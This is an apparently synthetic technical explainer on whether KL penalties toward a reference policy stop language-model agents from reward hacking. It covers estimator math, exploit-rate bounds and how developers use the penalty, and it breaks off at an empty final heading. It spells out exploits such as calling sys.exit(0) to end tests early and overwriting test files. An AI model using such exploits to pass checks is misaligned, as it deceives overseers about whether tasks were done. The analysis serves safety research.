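# Does KL regularization toward a reference policy keep language-model agents from exploiting their tasks?

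## Agents, exploits and the KL penalty

KL regularization is a technique for keeping a language model close to an earlier version of itself during reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. KL regularization subtracts from the score a penalty that grows as the model's behaviour moves away from the earlier version's. KL stands for Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, the mathematicians who defined the underlying measure of difference between two probability distributions.

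Developers adopted the KL penalty for models that write one short reply. Many models now work as agents on tasks with many steps, where getting a good score is sometimes easier than doing the task. The penalty might discourage these shortcuts, since the reference model presumably seldom took them. Whether it does depends on exactly what the penalty measures.

### Agents and exploits

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word. An agent is a language model that can also act by writing commands that other software carries out. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a standard formal description in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. The agent receives a task and writes a turn, such as a search query or a tool call. The software returns a result, which becomes part of the agent's input, and the agent writes its next turn. This repeats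 until the agent gives a final answer. The last token then receives a reward, a single number for the whole attempt, and every earlier token receives zero. A run (or trajectory) is one complete attempt, including all the agent's tokens and the results it gets back. Ren and colleagues examined 2,048 runs of a search agent and counted 16,323 turns, about eight per run.

Older training on human preferences used much simpler episodes, each consisting of one prompt and one reply (*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, 2025).

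In coding tasks, the reward usually comes from a verifier, a program or model that accepts or rejects the attempt. The verifier is commonly a test suite. An exploit is a way to earn the reward or pass the check without doing the task as intended. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model uses exploits on an imperfect reward.

An agent can exploit some coding tasks by ending the test script early. Suppose the task is to write a Python function that checks whether one list contains another. A test script calls the function on a few examples and checks each answer with an assertion, and a wrong answer raises an error that marks the solution as incorrect. But a Python program can stop itself at any point with the command `sys.exit(0)`, where zero is the conventional code for finishing without problems. If the function contains only that command, the script ends at the first call, before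 any assertion runs. The verifier reads the zero and records a pass.

Models quickly learn to exploit their tasks when training rewards it. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so honest work generally went unrewarded. In the runs where the model learned to hack at all, the hacking rate (the share of all attempts that use an exploit) reached about 100% by the end of the 24 training steps. This result shows how quickly a model can learn to hack, but it is weak evidence of how often the same thing happens elsewhere, because the prompt described the early exit and one other exploit in advance, and each attempt was a single reply with no tool calls.

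### Policies and the distance between them

Reinforcement learning treats a model as a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token, given the context so far. An agent's context includes tool results, which the policy does not choose. The probability of a whole turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

The KL penalty measures how far the model being trained has moved from a fixed earlier model, called the reference policy or reference model. According to Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, the reference is usually the supervised model that reinforcement learning starts from, which has already been trained on examples of good replies. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025), which proposes loosening the penalty on selected tokens, instead uses the earlier pretrained model, which has only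 learned to predict text.

KL divergence measures how much the trained policy differs from the reference. For each action the trained policy takes, we divide the probability it gave that action by the probability the reference gives it, then take the logarithm. The average of these logarithms over everything the trained policy does is its KL divergence from the reference, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. The divergence is zero when the policies are identical, and it is never negative.

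Take a case with two outcomes. The reference does X 1% of the time and something else 99% of the time. After training, the policy does X 50% of the time. Then

KL = 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.99) ≈ 1.96 − 0.34 ≈ 1.61 nats.

If training makes X certain, the second term is zero and the first is ln(1 / 0.01), about 4.6 nats. In general, making a behavior certain requires a KL divergence of ln(1/p) nats, where p is the behavior's probability under the reference policy.

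KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of the two policies matters. Swapping them would average over the reference's behavior instead of the trained policy's. In the table, the trained policy's probability of X stays at 50% while X becomes rarer under the reference.

| The reference does X | KL(trained‖reference), in nats | KL(reference‖trained), in nats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 time in 100 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
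| 1 time in 10,000 | 3.91 | 0.69 |
| 1 time in 1,000,000 | 6.21 | 0.69 |

The middle column has no upper limit, and the divergence is infinite if the reference never does X. The right-hand column levels off just under 0.7 because it averages over the reference's behavior, which rarely includes X. Training uses the first direction, KL(trained‖reference), which penalizes the policy much more for doing things the reference almost never does than for giving up things the reference does. If the policy drops a habit that the reference shows half the time, the divergence is only ln 2, about 0.69 nats.

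Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, say that KL divergence favours safety because it is sensitive to actions that are rare under the reference policy, while other measures can miss a new and rare behaviour. Suppose a policy shifts one percentage point of probability. Shifting it between two everyday actions, so that a 50–50 split becomes 51–49, gives a KL divergence of 0.0002 nats. Shifting it onto an action that the reference takes once in a million times gives about 0.08 nats, some 400 times as much. A measure that only counts how much probability has moved gives both changes the same value.

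The KL penalty seems to strongly discourage exploits that rely on text the reference policy would almost never produce. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for token strings that would score highly with an automatic grader. The best string they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under their reference, a Llama 2 chat model. By their calculation, a policy that produced this string in one reply out of a hundred, and otherwise matched the reference's reward, would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference.

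### The training objective

With these pieces the objective fits on one line. Training looks for the policy that maximises

expected reward − β × KL(trained policy‖reference policy),

where both terms are averages over the training tasks. The KL coefficient β sets how much reward one nat of divergence costs. At β = 0 the penalty disappears, and as β grows the best policy moves back toward the reference.

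A large enough reward can outweigh the KL penalty. Suppose that X in the example above is an exploit that earns a reward of 1, and that everything else earns 0. Making X certain raises the expected reward from 0.01 to 1 and the KL divergence from 0 to 4.6 nats. This increases the reward minus the penalty whenever β is below about 0.21. A KL budget, which is a hard cap on the total divergence over a run, would limit the divergence however large the reward.

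In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained coding models with β at 0, 0.005 and 0.02. At the highest value, a divergence of 4.6 nats would incur a penalty of 0.09, against a reward gain of 0.99. This comparison is rough because training programs differ in how they estimate the divergence and scale the reward and the penalty. In a second set of experiments, they fixed β at 0. Developers choose whether to use the penalty in each training run, and some runs, at least in research, omit it, although Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models were KL-regularized.

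### Where the penalty came from

The KL penalty is older than language-model agents, and its early uses addressed other problems. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained small networks to generate melodies and the text codes of molecules. A network trained only to predict the next note produced tunes that wandered, so the team trained it further with a reward based on some rules of music theory. But such rules capture only part of what makes a melody good, and training on them alone could overwrite what the network had learned from real music. To preserve what the rules left out, the team kept a frozen copy of the original network and penalised divergence from it, an idea they took from a branch of control theory called KL control.

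Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Their reward came from a reward model, a second network that learns from human comparisons to predict which text people will prefer. In one task the policy continued a passage from a book by 24 tokens, and people compared the continuations for style alone. The penalty kept the text coherent and on topic, preserved some variety in the output, and kept the policy within the range where the reward model's scores were meaningful. In some experiments the team adjusted β during training to steer the divergence toward a chosen value, in one case 8 nats. A divergence of 8 nats is enough for the policy to always do something the reference does about once in 3,000 attempts.

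The next two OpenAI projects gave the penalty a narrower purpose. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its summaries similar to those the reward model had seen in training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the penalty at each token when they trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They said they did this to mitigate over-optimization of the reward model, which happens when a policy's score keeps rising after it has stopped tracking what people want. In both projects, each episode was still a single prompt and reply.

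Later accounts mostly repeat these reasons. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) discusses the KL penalty as a way to keep training stable, by guarding against policies that exploit a faulty reward model and end up writing nonsense. Kwa and colleagues say its main purpose is to limit the damage from reward-model errors, and add that it can prevent unstable behaviour.

These purposes apply only partly to coding agents. A reward model learns from a sample of texts and becomes unreliable far from them, so staying near the reference keeps the policy where the scores are reliable. A test suite has no such region of reliability. The early exit always passes a careless test script, and it takes only two short lines of ordinary Python. Whether the penalty discourages it depends on how likely the reference was to write those lines, not on the tests.

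### Training and use

The KL penalty acts only during training. When a deployed agent chooses its next token, the computer evaluates only the trained policy, without comparing it to the reference or subtracting anything for divergence. The penalty therefore differs from inference-time safeguards, which operate while the agent works, such as a monitor that reads its commands or a sandbox that blocks some of them. Any restraint that remains after training is in the model's weights, and divergence from the reference was measured only on the training tasks.

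Exploits therefore fall into two groups, and the penalty affects them differently. The first group consists of exploits that the model learns in training and repeats in use. The early exit in Jose and Stastny's experiment would be an example if the trained model also did it in a real code base. The penalty can discourage such an exploit only during training, so if the reward outweighs it then, the penalty won't stop the model from using the exploit later.

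Other exploits first appear after training, when an agent encounters a tool or checker that training didn't include. Neither the reward nor the penalty acted on these exploits directly, so the penalty can at most have kept the policy's general habits closer to the reference's. Both kinds of exploit can occur in one model. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned exploits suited to particular contexts and could sometimes find new ones in unfamiliar environments, although it generalised very little beyond seeking reward that was fairly easy to get.

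Even for the exploits that training does reach, the early experiments provide limited evidence. Ziegler's and Stiennon's teams applied the penalty to texts of 24 tokens or a few dozen, whereas an agent's run has many turns, each with many tokens. A departure from the reference that looks negligible at any one token may or may not stay negligible by the end of the run, so it is unclear whether limiting departures per token also limits them over whole runs. The reference policies also differ. The frozen network in the melody experiments was trained only on tunes, while a coding agent's reference was trained on a great deal of writing about software, including tricks for fooling test scripts. It is therefore unclear whether staying close to that reference is safe.

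## How the penalty is computed in practice

The objective above averages over every run the trained policy might produce. There are far too many possible runs to compute that average exactly, so training programs estimate the divergence from a sample of runs. The details of the estimate affect how strongly the penalty discourages an exploit.

### One training step

In each training step for an agent learning to fix bugs, the trained policy attempts each task in a batch several times, and the verifier scores every attempt. The program then passes the text of each finished run through both the trained policy and the reference. Since neither model has to generate text, one pass through each gives the probability of every token in the run. For each token the agent wrote, the program computes the log-ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the trained policy's probability to the reference's.

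The log-ratios of a run's tokens add up to the log-ratio of the whole run, and the average of these sums over many runs approaches the KL divergence. The program multiplies its estimate of the divergence by β, subtracts the result from the reward, and uses the difference to update the trained policy's weights.

### Three estimators

Practitioners call the plain log-ratio k1. It is right on average but noisy, and it is negative whenever the sampled token was likelier under the reference. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described two alternatives in a blog post. If r is the reference's probability for the sampled token divided by the trained policy's, the three estimators are

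k1 = −ln r

k2 = ½ (ln r)²

k3 = r − 1 − ln r

The extra term in k3, r − 1, averages zero over the trained policy's own samples, so it cancels much of the noise while keeping the average correct. The average of k2 is only approximately correct, but it is close when the two policies are close. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) compared the three estimators in a small simulation. With few samples, k2 and k3 were both more accurate than k1, but the error in k2 stopped shrinking as samples were added.

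| Token the trained policy sampled | Trained | Reference | k1 | k2 | k3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slightly less likely than before | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.47 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| First token of an exploit | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 9.21 | 42.4 | 8.21 |
| Old habit, now almost abandoned | 0.001 | 0.5 | −6.21 | 19.3 | 492.8 |

A program can also reduce the noise by using the probabilities of all possible next tokens at each position, not only the probability of the sampled token. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) derives such an estimator. This method needs more memory because a vocabulary can exceed 100,000 tokens.

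### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

Training moves the weights along a gradient, the direction that improves the objective fastest. Developers can subtract the penalty from the reward as a plain number, so that tokens with high log-ratios receive less reward and training makes them less likely. Or they can add the estimate to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and let the software differentiate it. InstructGPT put the penalty in the reward. GRPO, a common method that scores each attempt against others on the same prompt, popularised putting it in the loss.

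Tang and Munos show that the two placements are not equivalent. Changing the weights changes the log-ratios of tokens already sampled, and it also changes which tokens the policy will sample next. Differentiating the estimate accounts only for the first effect. With k1, the resulting gradient averages to exactly zero, so k1 in the loss adds noise without restraining the policy, whatever the value of β. k2 in the loss gives the right gradient, even though it is a biased estimate of the KL itself. k3, the usual choice in GRPO, gives the gradient of the opposite divergence, KL(reference‖trained).

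This matters for exploits because, as the table in the first section shows, KL(reference‖trained) hardly responds to how rare an action is under the reference. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that the correct gradient weights each sampled token by its log-ratio, while k3 in the loss weights it by 1 − r. For the exploit token in the table, the correct weight is 9.21, while the k3 weight is just under 1 and would remain so if the token's probability under the reference were a thousand times lower.

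Two programs with the same β can lead to policies that use the same exploit at very different rates, depending on the direction of the KL divergence they penalize. Under the intended objective, the best policy multiplies the reference's probability of each outcome by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that an exploit earns 1, everything else earns 0, the reference uses the exploit once in a million attempts, and β is 0.1. The exploit's probability rises by a factor of about 22,000, to 2%. With the divergence reversed, Tang and Munos's formula for the best policy gives 90%. The calculation treats the whole episode as a single choice and doesn't estimate how long training would take to find such a rare exploit.

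k3 in the loss also has the opposite fault. For the abandoned habit in the table, the correct weight is −6.21, but the k3 weight is −499, a huge pull back toward the reference. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, says that such unbounded weights make training noisy and unstable. DeepSeek's remedy is to multiply k3 by the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the run. This restores the correct weight for each token.

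Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss by training two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Training with k1 in the loss was often unstable, and when it was stable, the models performed about the same as with no penalty. Putting k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β they tried. Training was stable with k3 in the loss, but k1 in the reward, the only one of the four combinations with a correct gradient, produced more accurate models. The team measured only accuracy on mathematics and science questions, so the experiment doesn't show which combination best prevents hacking.

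When the penalty is in the loss, weighting single tokens correctly is not enough, because an early token also affects which tokens come later, and so affects their divergence. Tang and Munos point out that a loss computed token by token omits this effect. Suppose an agent opens the test file, which the reference often does too, and then edits the tests, which the reference rarely does. A token-level loss discourages the edit but not opening the file. A penalty in the reward can discourage opening the file as well, if the program includes the log-ratios of all later tokens in each token's penalty.

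All these results assume that the current policy generated the runs. Large training systems often learn from runs generated by a slightly older version of the policy, to avoid leaving hardware idle. In that case even k2 gives a biased gradient, according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), and Shah and colleagues say the same of all four ways of computing the penalty that they tested.

### Tool results and rare runs

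An agent's runs include tool results that the agent did not write, so training programs apply a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which tokens count. In *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026), which trains a search agent, the mask keeps only the tokens the policy generated. Prompts, search results and fetched pages stay in the context but do not contribute to the reward term or the KL term.

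Masking tool results leaves nothing out of the divergence. The probability that a command returns a particular result depends on the software, not on which model issued the command, so it is the same for both policies and cancels in the ratio of their probabilities.

The penalty depends only on how unusual the agent's text is to the reference policy, regardless of what the text does. A command that deletes a test suite is penalized no more than an equally rare harmless command. Context also affects the penalty, because the reference scores each token given everything before it. If a tool result mentions a way around the tests, the reference may give the corresponding command a higher probability, which reduces the penalty for the exploit.

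The penalty is also an average over runs. If the policy uses an exploit in one run out of a hundred, and the log-ratios of the exploit's tokens add up to 10, the exploit contributes only about 0.1 nats to the divergence. In a batch of eight attempts at a task, there is a 92% chance that no attempt uses the exploit. When none does, neither the reward nor a penalty based on sampled tokens acts on the exploit directly.

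### Summing and averaging over a run

The penalty for a run can be the sum of its per-token penalties or their average. Suppose an agent matches the reference policy at every token of a 20,000-token run except one, where it departs by 10 nats to use an exploit. The sum is 10 nats, but the average is 0.0005 nats per token. In a 50-token reply, the same departure would average 0.2 nats per token.

If β is 0.02 and the program subtracts β times the sum from the run's reward, the penalty for the exploit is 0.2 in both cases. If it subtracts β times the average instead, the penalty is 0.004 in the short reply and 0.00001 in the long run, which is 400 times smaller.

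The GRPO formula in *DeepSeek-V3.2* averages both the reward term and the penalty over the run's tokens. Averaging weakens the penalty relative to the reward only when the program averages the penalty alone. Before averaging, every token in a run gets a push equal to the run's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average. If one attempt in eight passes, by means of the exploit, its advantage is 1 − 1/8, or 0.875. At the exploit's token, the corrected penalty pushes back with β times the log-ratio, or 0.2. Dividing both numbers by the run's 20,000 tokens leaves the reward's push larger, and the same holds at any length. With uncorrected k3, the pushback before averaging would be at most 0.02.

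Summing the penalty causes a different problem in long runs, where small changes of wording can add more to the penalty than the exploit does. Changes that average 0.01 nats per token add up to 200 nats over 20,000 tokens, twenty times as much as the exploit. At β = 0.02, the penalty for them would be 4, while the maximum reward for a run is 1. Developers who sum the penalty therefore have reason to lower β as runs get longer. Tang and colleagues make a similar point about a squared penalty on whole sequences. Its gradient grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so β has to shrink by the same factor to keep the restraint constant. Lowering β by a factor of 400 when moving from 50-token replies to 20,000-token runs would also divide the penalty on the exploit in those runs by 400, as averaging does.

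A summed penalty also penalizes some kinds of change more than others. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) separates a reasoning model's policy into a part that generates text and a part that makes decisions. The penalty for changing the text grows with the text's length, while the penalty for changing a decision is roughly constant. The paper is about how models learn to reflect on their answers, but a choice between solving a problem and bypassing its tests can also depend on only a few tokens.

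### Ratio clipping

GRPO also restrains the policy with ratio clipping, which is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. Training often splits a batch of runs into several updates, so the policy changes while it is still learning from the same runs. Clipping compares each token's current probability with its probability under the policy that generated the run. Once the ratio of the two passes a limit, such as 1.2, the token no longer contributes to updates that would move the ratio further in that direction.

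Clipping limits each step but not the total distance, because the comparison starts over with every new batch. If each batch raises a token's probability by a factor of 1.2, then 50 batches take it from one in 10,000 to 91%. A KL penalty with a fixed reference would measure the whole change, about 9 nats. When a program makes only one update per batch, the ratio is always 1 and clipping has no effect.

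A training objective can include both a KL penalty and clipping even when only clipping is in use. *DeepTool* (2026), a method for training models to reason with tools, includes the KL term in its objective but lists a KL coefficient of 0.0. It describes clipping as a way to prevent excessive deviation from the reference policy, although clipping does not prevent this.

### Adaptive coefficients and reference resets

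Some programs use an adaptive β. After each batch, they compare the measured divergence with a target, raising β if the divergence is too high and lowering it if it is too low. Ziegler's team did this in its early experiments with GPT-2. An adaptive β works somewhat like a KL budget, since a persistently large reward leads to a larger β rather than to unlimited drift. But it controls only the total divergence. While a policy stays below the target, the penalty keeps weakening, and the policy can use the remaining divergence for an exploit as easily as for better work.

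Other programs reset the reference during training, making the current policy the new reference and returning the measured divergence to zero. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) usually reset the reference every 200 training steps. Earlier researchers introduced resets to stop the penalty from overwhelming the reward late in training.

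Resets weaken the tie to the original model by an amount that one can calculate. As before, the best policy in a single stage is proportional to

reference × exp(reward/β).

In the second stage this policy serves as the reference, so the best policy gains another factor of exp(reward/β). After k stages it is proportional to

original reference × exp(k × reward/β),

which is the best policy for one stage with a coefficient of β/k. Five stages at β = 0.3 therefore have the same optimum as one stage at 0.06.

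In the earlier example, an exploit earns 1 where everything else earns 0, and the original reference uses it once in a million attempts. At β = 0.3, each stage multiplies the exploit's odds by about 28. Its probability is below 0.003% after one stage but about 94% after five. The penalty has the same strength in every stage, but nothing limits the total drift from the original reference if the resets continue.

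The equivalence between resets and a weaker fixed penalty assumes that every stage reaches its optimum, which seldom happens in real training. Ackermann and colleagues found that the two methods produced policies of different quality, even when the reward model scored them about equally.

### Who uses the penalty now

Developers who publish their methods differ on whether to use the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues report that the teams behind Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo dropped it in reinforcement learning with checkable answers, which let their models move further from the starting point. The team behind Moonshot AI's Kimi models kept a penalty to stabilise training.

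The penalty can also use a reference that changes during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a Kimi-style objective whose log-ratio compares the current policy with the policy at the start of each training round. The reference therefore resets every round, so the penalty slows the policy's movement without tying it to the original model.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a standard GRPO objective with an uncorrected k3 penalty. A year later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* kept the penalty but corrected the estimator. It also reported that the best penalty strength varied by domain, and that a weak penalty or none could work better in areas such as mathematics.

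*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using KL divergence to merge more than ten specialist models into one. DeepSeek first trains the specialists for different domains, partly by reinforcement learning. The final model then generates its own runs, and training minimises its KL divergence from the specialists, computed over the full vocabulary because single-token estimates were too noisy. The formula resembles the KL penalty, but the specialists have already been through reinforcement learning, so this step would pass on any exploit they had learned.

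Training libraries leave many of these choices to their users. Shah and colleagues list the settings that put k1 in the reward in three popular libraries, VeRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL. A fourth, Prime-RL, appears to have removed its KL loss term entirely. A statement that a model "used KL regularization" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the estimator, its placement, β, how length was treated and the reset schedule.

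Closed laboratories disclose less about the penalty, though OpenAI described its own in detail when it published InstructGPT's training method in 2022. Anthropic has published research on reward hacking in its own training environments without releasing the full details of its training methods, so outside researchers who wanted to reproduce the results had to build their own version with open models. They could vary β in that version but could not check what Anthropic had used.

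## From a limit on tokens to a limit on whole runs

A policy that diverges from its reference by 0.001 nats per token is hard to tell apart from it at any one token, since a divergence of that size turns a 50–50 choice between two words into roughly 52–48. But an exploit is a property of a whole run, and an agent's run can be tens of thousands of tokens long. The room for exploits therefore depends on how these small divergences add up over the run.

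### Adding up the divergence

Both policies face the same tasks and tools, so only the agent's own tokens affect the ratio of the probabilities that the two policies give to a run, as *InterQ-RL* (2026) shows for agents. The log-ratio of the run is the sum over those tokens:

ln [trained(run) / reference(run)] = Σ ln [trained(token | history) / reference(token | history)]

The history of a token is everything that comes before it in the run, including tool results.

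The average of the left-hand side over the trained policy's runs is the KL divergence for whole runs. On the right, fix one history and average over the tokens the trained policy might write next. The result is, by definition, the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at that point. Averaging again over the histories that the trained policy reaches gives the chain rule:

KL(whole run) = expected sum, over the agent's tokens, of KL(next token)

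*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) proves the rule for single replies. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) uses it for whole runs, with actions in place of tokens, to compare agents built on different models.

A low divergence per token therefore limits the divergence of a run only if the run's length is limited too. Ren and colleagues use the rule to show that if the divergence at every token in a single turn is at most δ, the divergence over the turn is at most δ times the maximum number of tokens in a turn.

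A run's total KL divergence does not depend on when the divergence occurs. Cohen and colleagues point out that a policy can stay close to its reference early on and save its KL budget for later. An agent that matches the reference for 39 tool calls and departs from it at the fortieth can have the same total as one that drifts slightly at every call.

### How likely an exploit can become

Let E be any event that can happen in a run, such as the agent overwriting a test file. E has probability p under the reference policy and q under the trained policy. The divergence over whole runs, D, limits how far q can rise above p.

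To see why, sort all possible runs into those with E and those without. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, splits the divergence between two distributions in this way:

D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) + q × KL(among runs with E) + (1 − q) × KL(among runs without E)

The first line of reasoning concerns only how often E happens, which the two logarithms measure. The two KL terms measure other changes, such as a new way of going about E. They are never negative, so the terms with the logarithms add up to at most D. Writing those terms out gives

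q ln(1/p) + (1 − q) ln(1/(1 − p)) + [q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q)] ≤ D

The term with 1/(1 − p) is never negative, so the inequality still holds without it. The bracket is never below −ln 2, its value at q = ½. This leaves q ln(1/p) − ln 2 ≤ D, or

q ≤ (D + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, prove a more general version that also covers averages over many pairs of distributions. Training averages the divergence over tasks, so the bound applies to the average rate of E, and the rate on a single task can be much higher. For example, an average of 20 nats over 100 tasks could be 2,000 nats on one task and none on the others.

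The argument holds whether E is good or bad. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies the same two-outcome inequality to a model learning mathematics, where E is a correct answer.

Less reassuringly, the smallest KL divergence that makes E certain is ln(1/p) nats for a whole run, however long the run is. A policy achieves this minimum by dropping all the reference's runs without E and scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1. In the formula for D, q is now 1, so the logarithms contribute ln(1/p). The runs with E keep their relative probabilities from the reference, so the KL terms contribute nothing.

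This construction works only if E depends on the agent's own choices. If an exploit succeeds only when a server happens to time out, no policy can guarantee it. The KL divergence required is exactly ln(1/p) when the same commands always return the same results.

Training with the KL penalty favors policies of this kind. The best policy rescales the reference's probability for each run by a factor that depends only on the run's reward. Runs that use the exploit and earn the same reward therefore keep their relative probabilities, so the policy doesn't add to its divergence by using the exploit in an unusual way.

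### A short reply and a long run

Suppose training ends with an average divergence of 0.001 nats per token. A reply of 200 tokens then has a total divergence of 0.2 nats. If the reference would use some exploit in one reply out of 10,000, the bound limits the trained policy's exploit rate to (0.2 + 0.69) / 9.21, or about 10%. This bound is looser than necessary because it replaces the bracket with −ln 2. Solving the two-outcome inequality without that replacement gives a limit of about 4%. The inequality has no closed-form solution, but a computer can solve it numerically, as the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out. The 4% limit is 400 times the reference's rate, but at least 96% of replies would still be free of the exploit.

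An agent that makes forty tool calls and writes 500 tokens for each produces 20,000 tokens in a run. At the same divergence per token as the short reply, its total divergence is 20 nats. That is enough for the agent to always use an exploit that the reference would use about twice in a billion runs, since ln(1/p) equals 20 when p is about 0.000000002. A developer who tested the reference beforehand would almost certainly not have seen that exploit.

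The table gives the numerical solution for the highest rate that each total allows. The last row uses Kwa and colleagues' high-scoring string, which has a log-probability of about −1,340.

| The reference does E | 0.2 nats (200 tokens) | 2 nats (2,000 tokens) | 20 nats (20,000 tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 time in 10,000 | 4% | 28% | 100% |
| 1 time in a million | 2.2% | 18% | 100% |
| 1 time in a billion | 1.3% | 11% | 97% |
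| 1 time in a trillion | 0.9% | 8% | 74% |
| Kwa and colleagues' string | 0.015% | 0.15% | 1.5% |

Even at 20 nats, the bound still keeps an exploit rare if it requires a long stretch of text that the reference would almost never produce. In short replies, it also limits exploits that are merely uncommon under the reference. Outcomes that are impossible under the reference stay impossible, but this seldom helps because a language model normally gives every token some probability.

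These figures are upper bounds, which a policy reaches only if the reward favors the exploit and all of the policy's divergence comes from it. If 15 of the 20 nats come from better ways of searching a code base, only 5 remain for an exploit. The total doesn't show how much of the divergence comes from each.

### Why a few tokens are enough

An exploit can be cheap because the agent needs to depart from the reference only briefly. Consider again the policy made by keeping only the reference's runs with E. By Bayes' rule, its log-ratio at each token is

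ln [reference's chance of E after the token / reference's chance of E before the token]

The policy therefore incurs the KL penalty on the tokens that make the exploit more likely. Suppose E is overwriting the tests, and the reference policy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing this at the start of a run. After the agent writes that it could change the tests instead of the code, the chance rises to 1 in 10. When it opens the test file for editing, the chance rises to 1 in 2, and the first altered line makes it certain.

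| What the agent writes | Reference's chance of E afterward | Cost in nats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A remark that it could change the tests | 1 in 10 | 6.9 |
| A command that opens the test file for editing | 1 in 2 | 1.6 |
| The first altered line | Certain | 0.7 |

The KL terms add up to 9.2 nats, which is ln(10,000). Nothing after the first altered line adds to the total, because the reference policy would also finish a half-completed edit.

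*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) splits the divergence for a single action into one part for the agent's choice of action and another for the wording of that action. If the wording affects neither the reward nor what happens next, the best policy keeps the reference's wording and diverges only in its choice of action.

### How reinforcement learning spreads its changes

Measurements on mathematics problems suggest that reinforcement learning concentrates its changes in few tokens. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared four pairs of models, each consisting of an original and its RL-trained version. They had the original solve problems and recorded which next token both models ranked first at every position. The two disagreed at only 1–4% of positions, and the trained model's first choice was nearly always among the original's top five.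 The disagreements fell where the original was unusually uncertain about the next token.

The team then let the original model write, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two disagreed. Both models always wrote their top-ranked token, so correcting every disagreement produces the trained model's answer almost by definition, and the accuracy matched exactly as expected. The experiment is informative because so few corrections were needed and because random substitutions did not help.

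*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, reports a stronger test. The team sampled tokens at random instead of always taking the most likely one, and swapped tokens between the models only where their predictions differed by more than a threshold. The original model, Qwen2.5-32B, solved about 8% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Taking an average of 38 tokens per answer from a trained version raised this to over 25%, about the trained version's own level. In the reverse test, 29 tokens from the original lowered the trained version's score to about 8%. With a second trained version, which had learned more, it took 280 tokens, or 7.8% of each answer, to raise the original's score from 8% to over 44%.

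The second version was trained without a KL penalty, yet its predictions were almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions. Reinforcement learning can thus leave most predictions nearly the same even without a penalty, so a low average divergence per token is weak evidence that a penalty has restrained the model.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) measured how much training changed the log-probability of each token in a model's answers, again to mathematics problems. The 5% of tokens that changed most accounted for half of the total change, and the top 10% for 70%. These figures describe changes in log-probability, not KL divergence. According to the paper, whether the pattern holds for agents that use tools has yet to be measured.

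The closest evidence on agents comes from *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which studied runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The trained agent's single actions were fairly typical of the original model. Their average negative log-probability under the original model was 12.2, against 10.3 for that model's own actions. Over a whole successful run, however, the log-ratio between the trained and original models reached about 228 nats, compared with 26 for the original model's own successful runs.

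The figure of 228 covers the agent's reasoning as well as its commands. It is not exactly a KL divergence, because it leaves out failed runs. A KL divergence that large would allow an agent to do in every run something that the reference does once in 10<sup>99</sup> runs. The log-ratio grew as the runs went on, so these agents did not depart from the reference at only one point. Zhu and colleagues were not looking for exploits. They found that training had made the agents better at recovering from errors, so useful learning can evidently involve a large divergence.

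### The silent teacher

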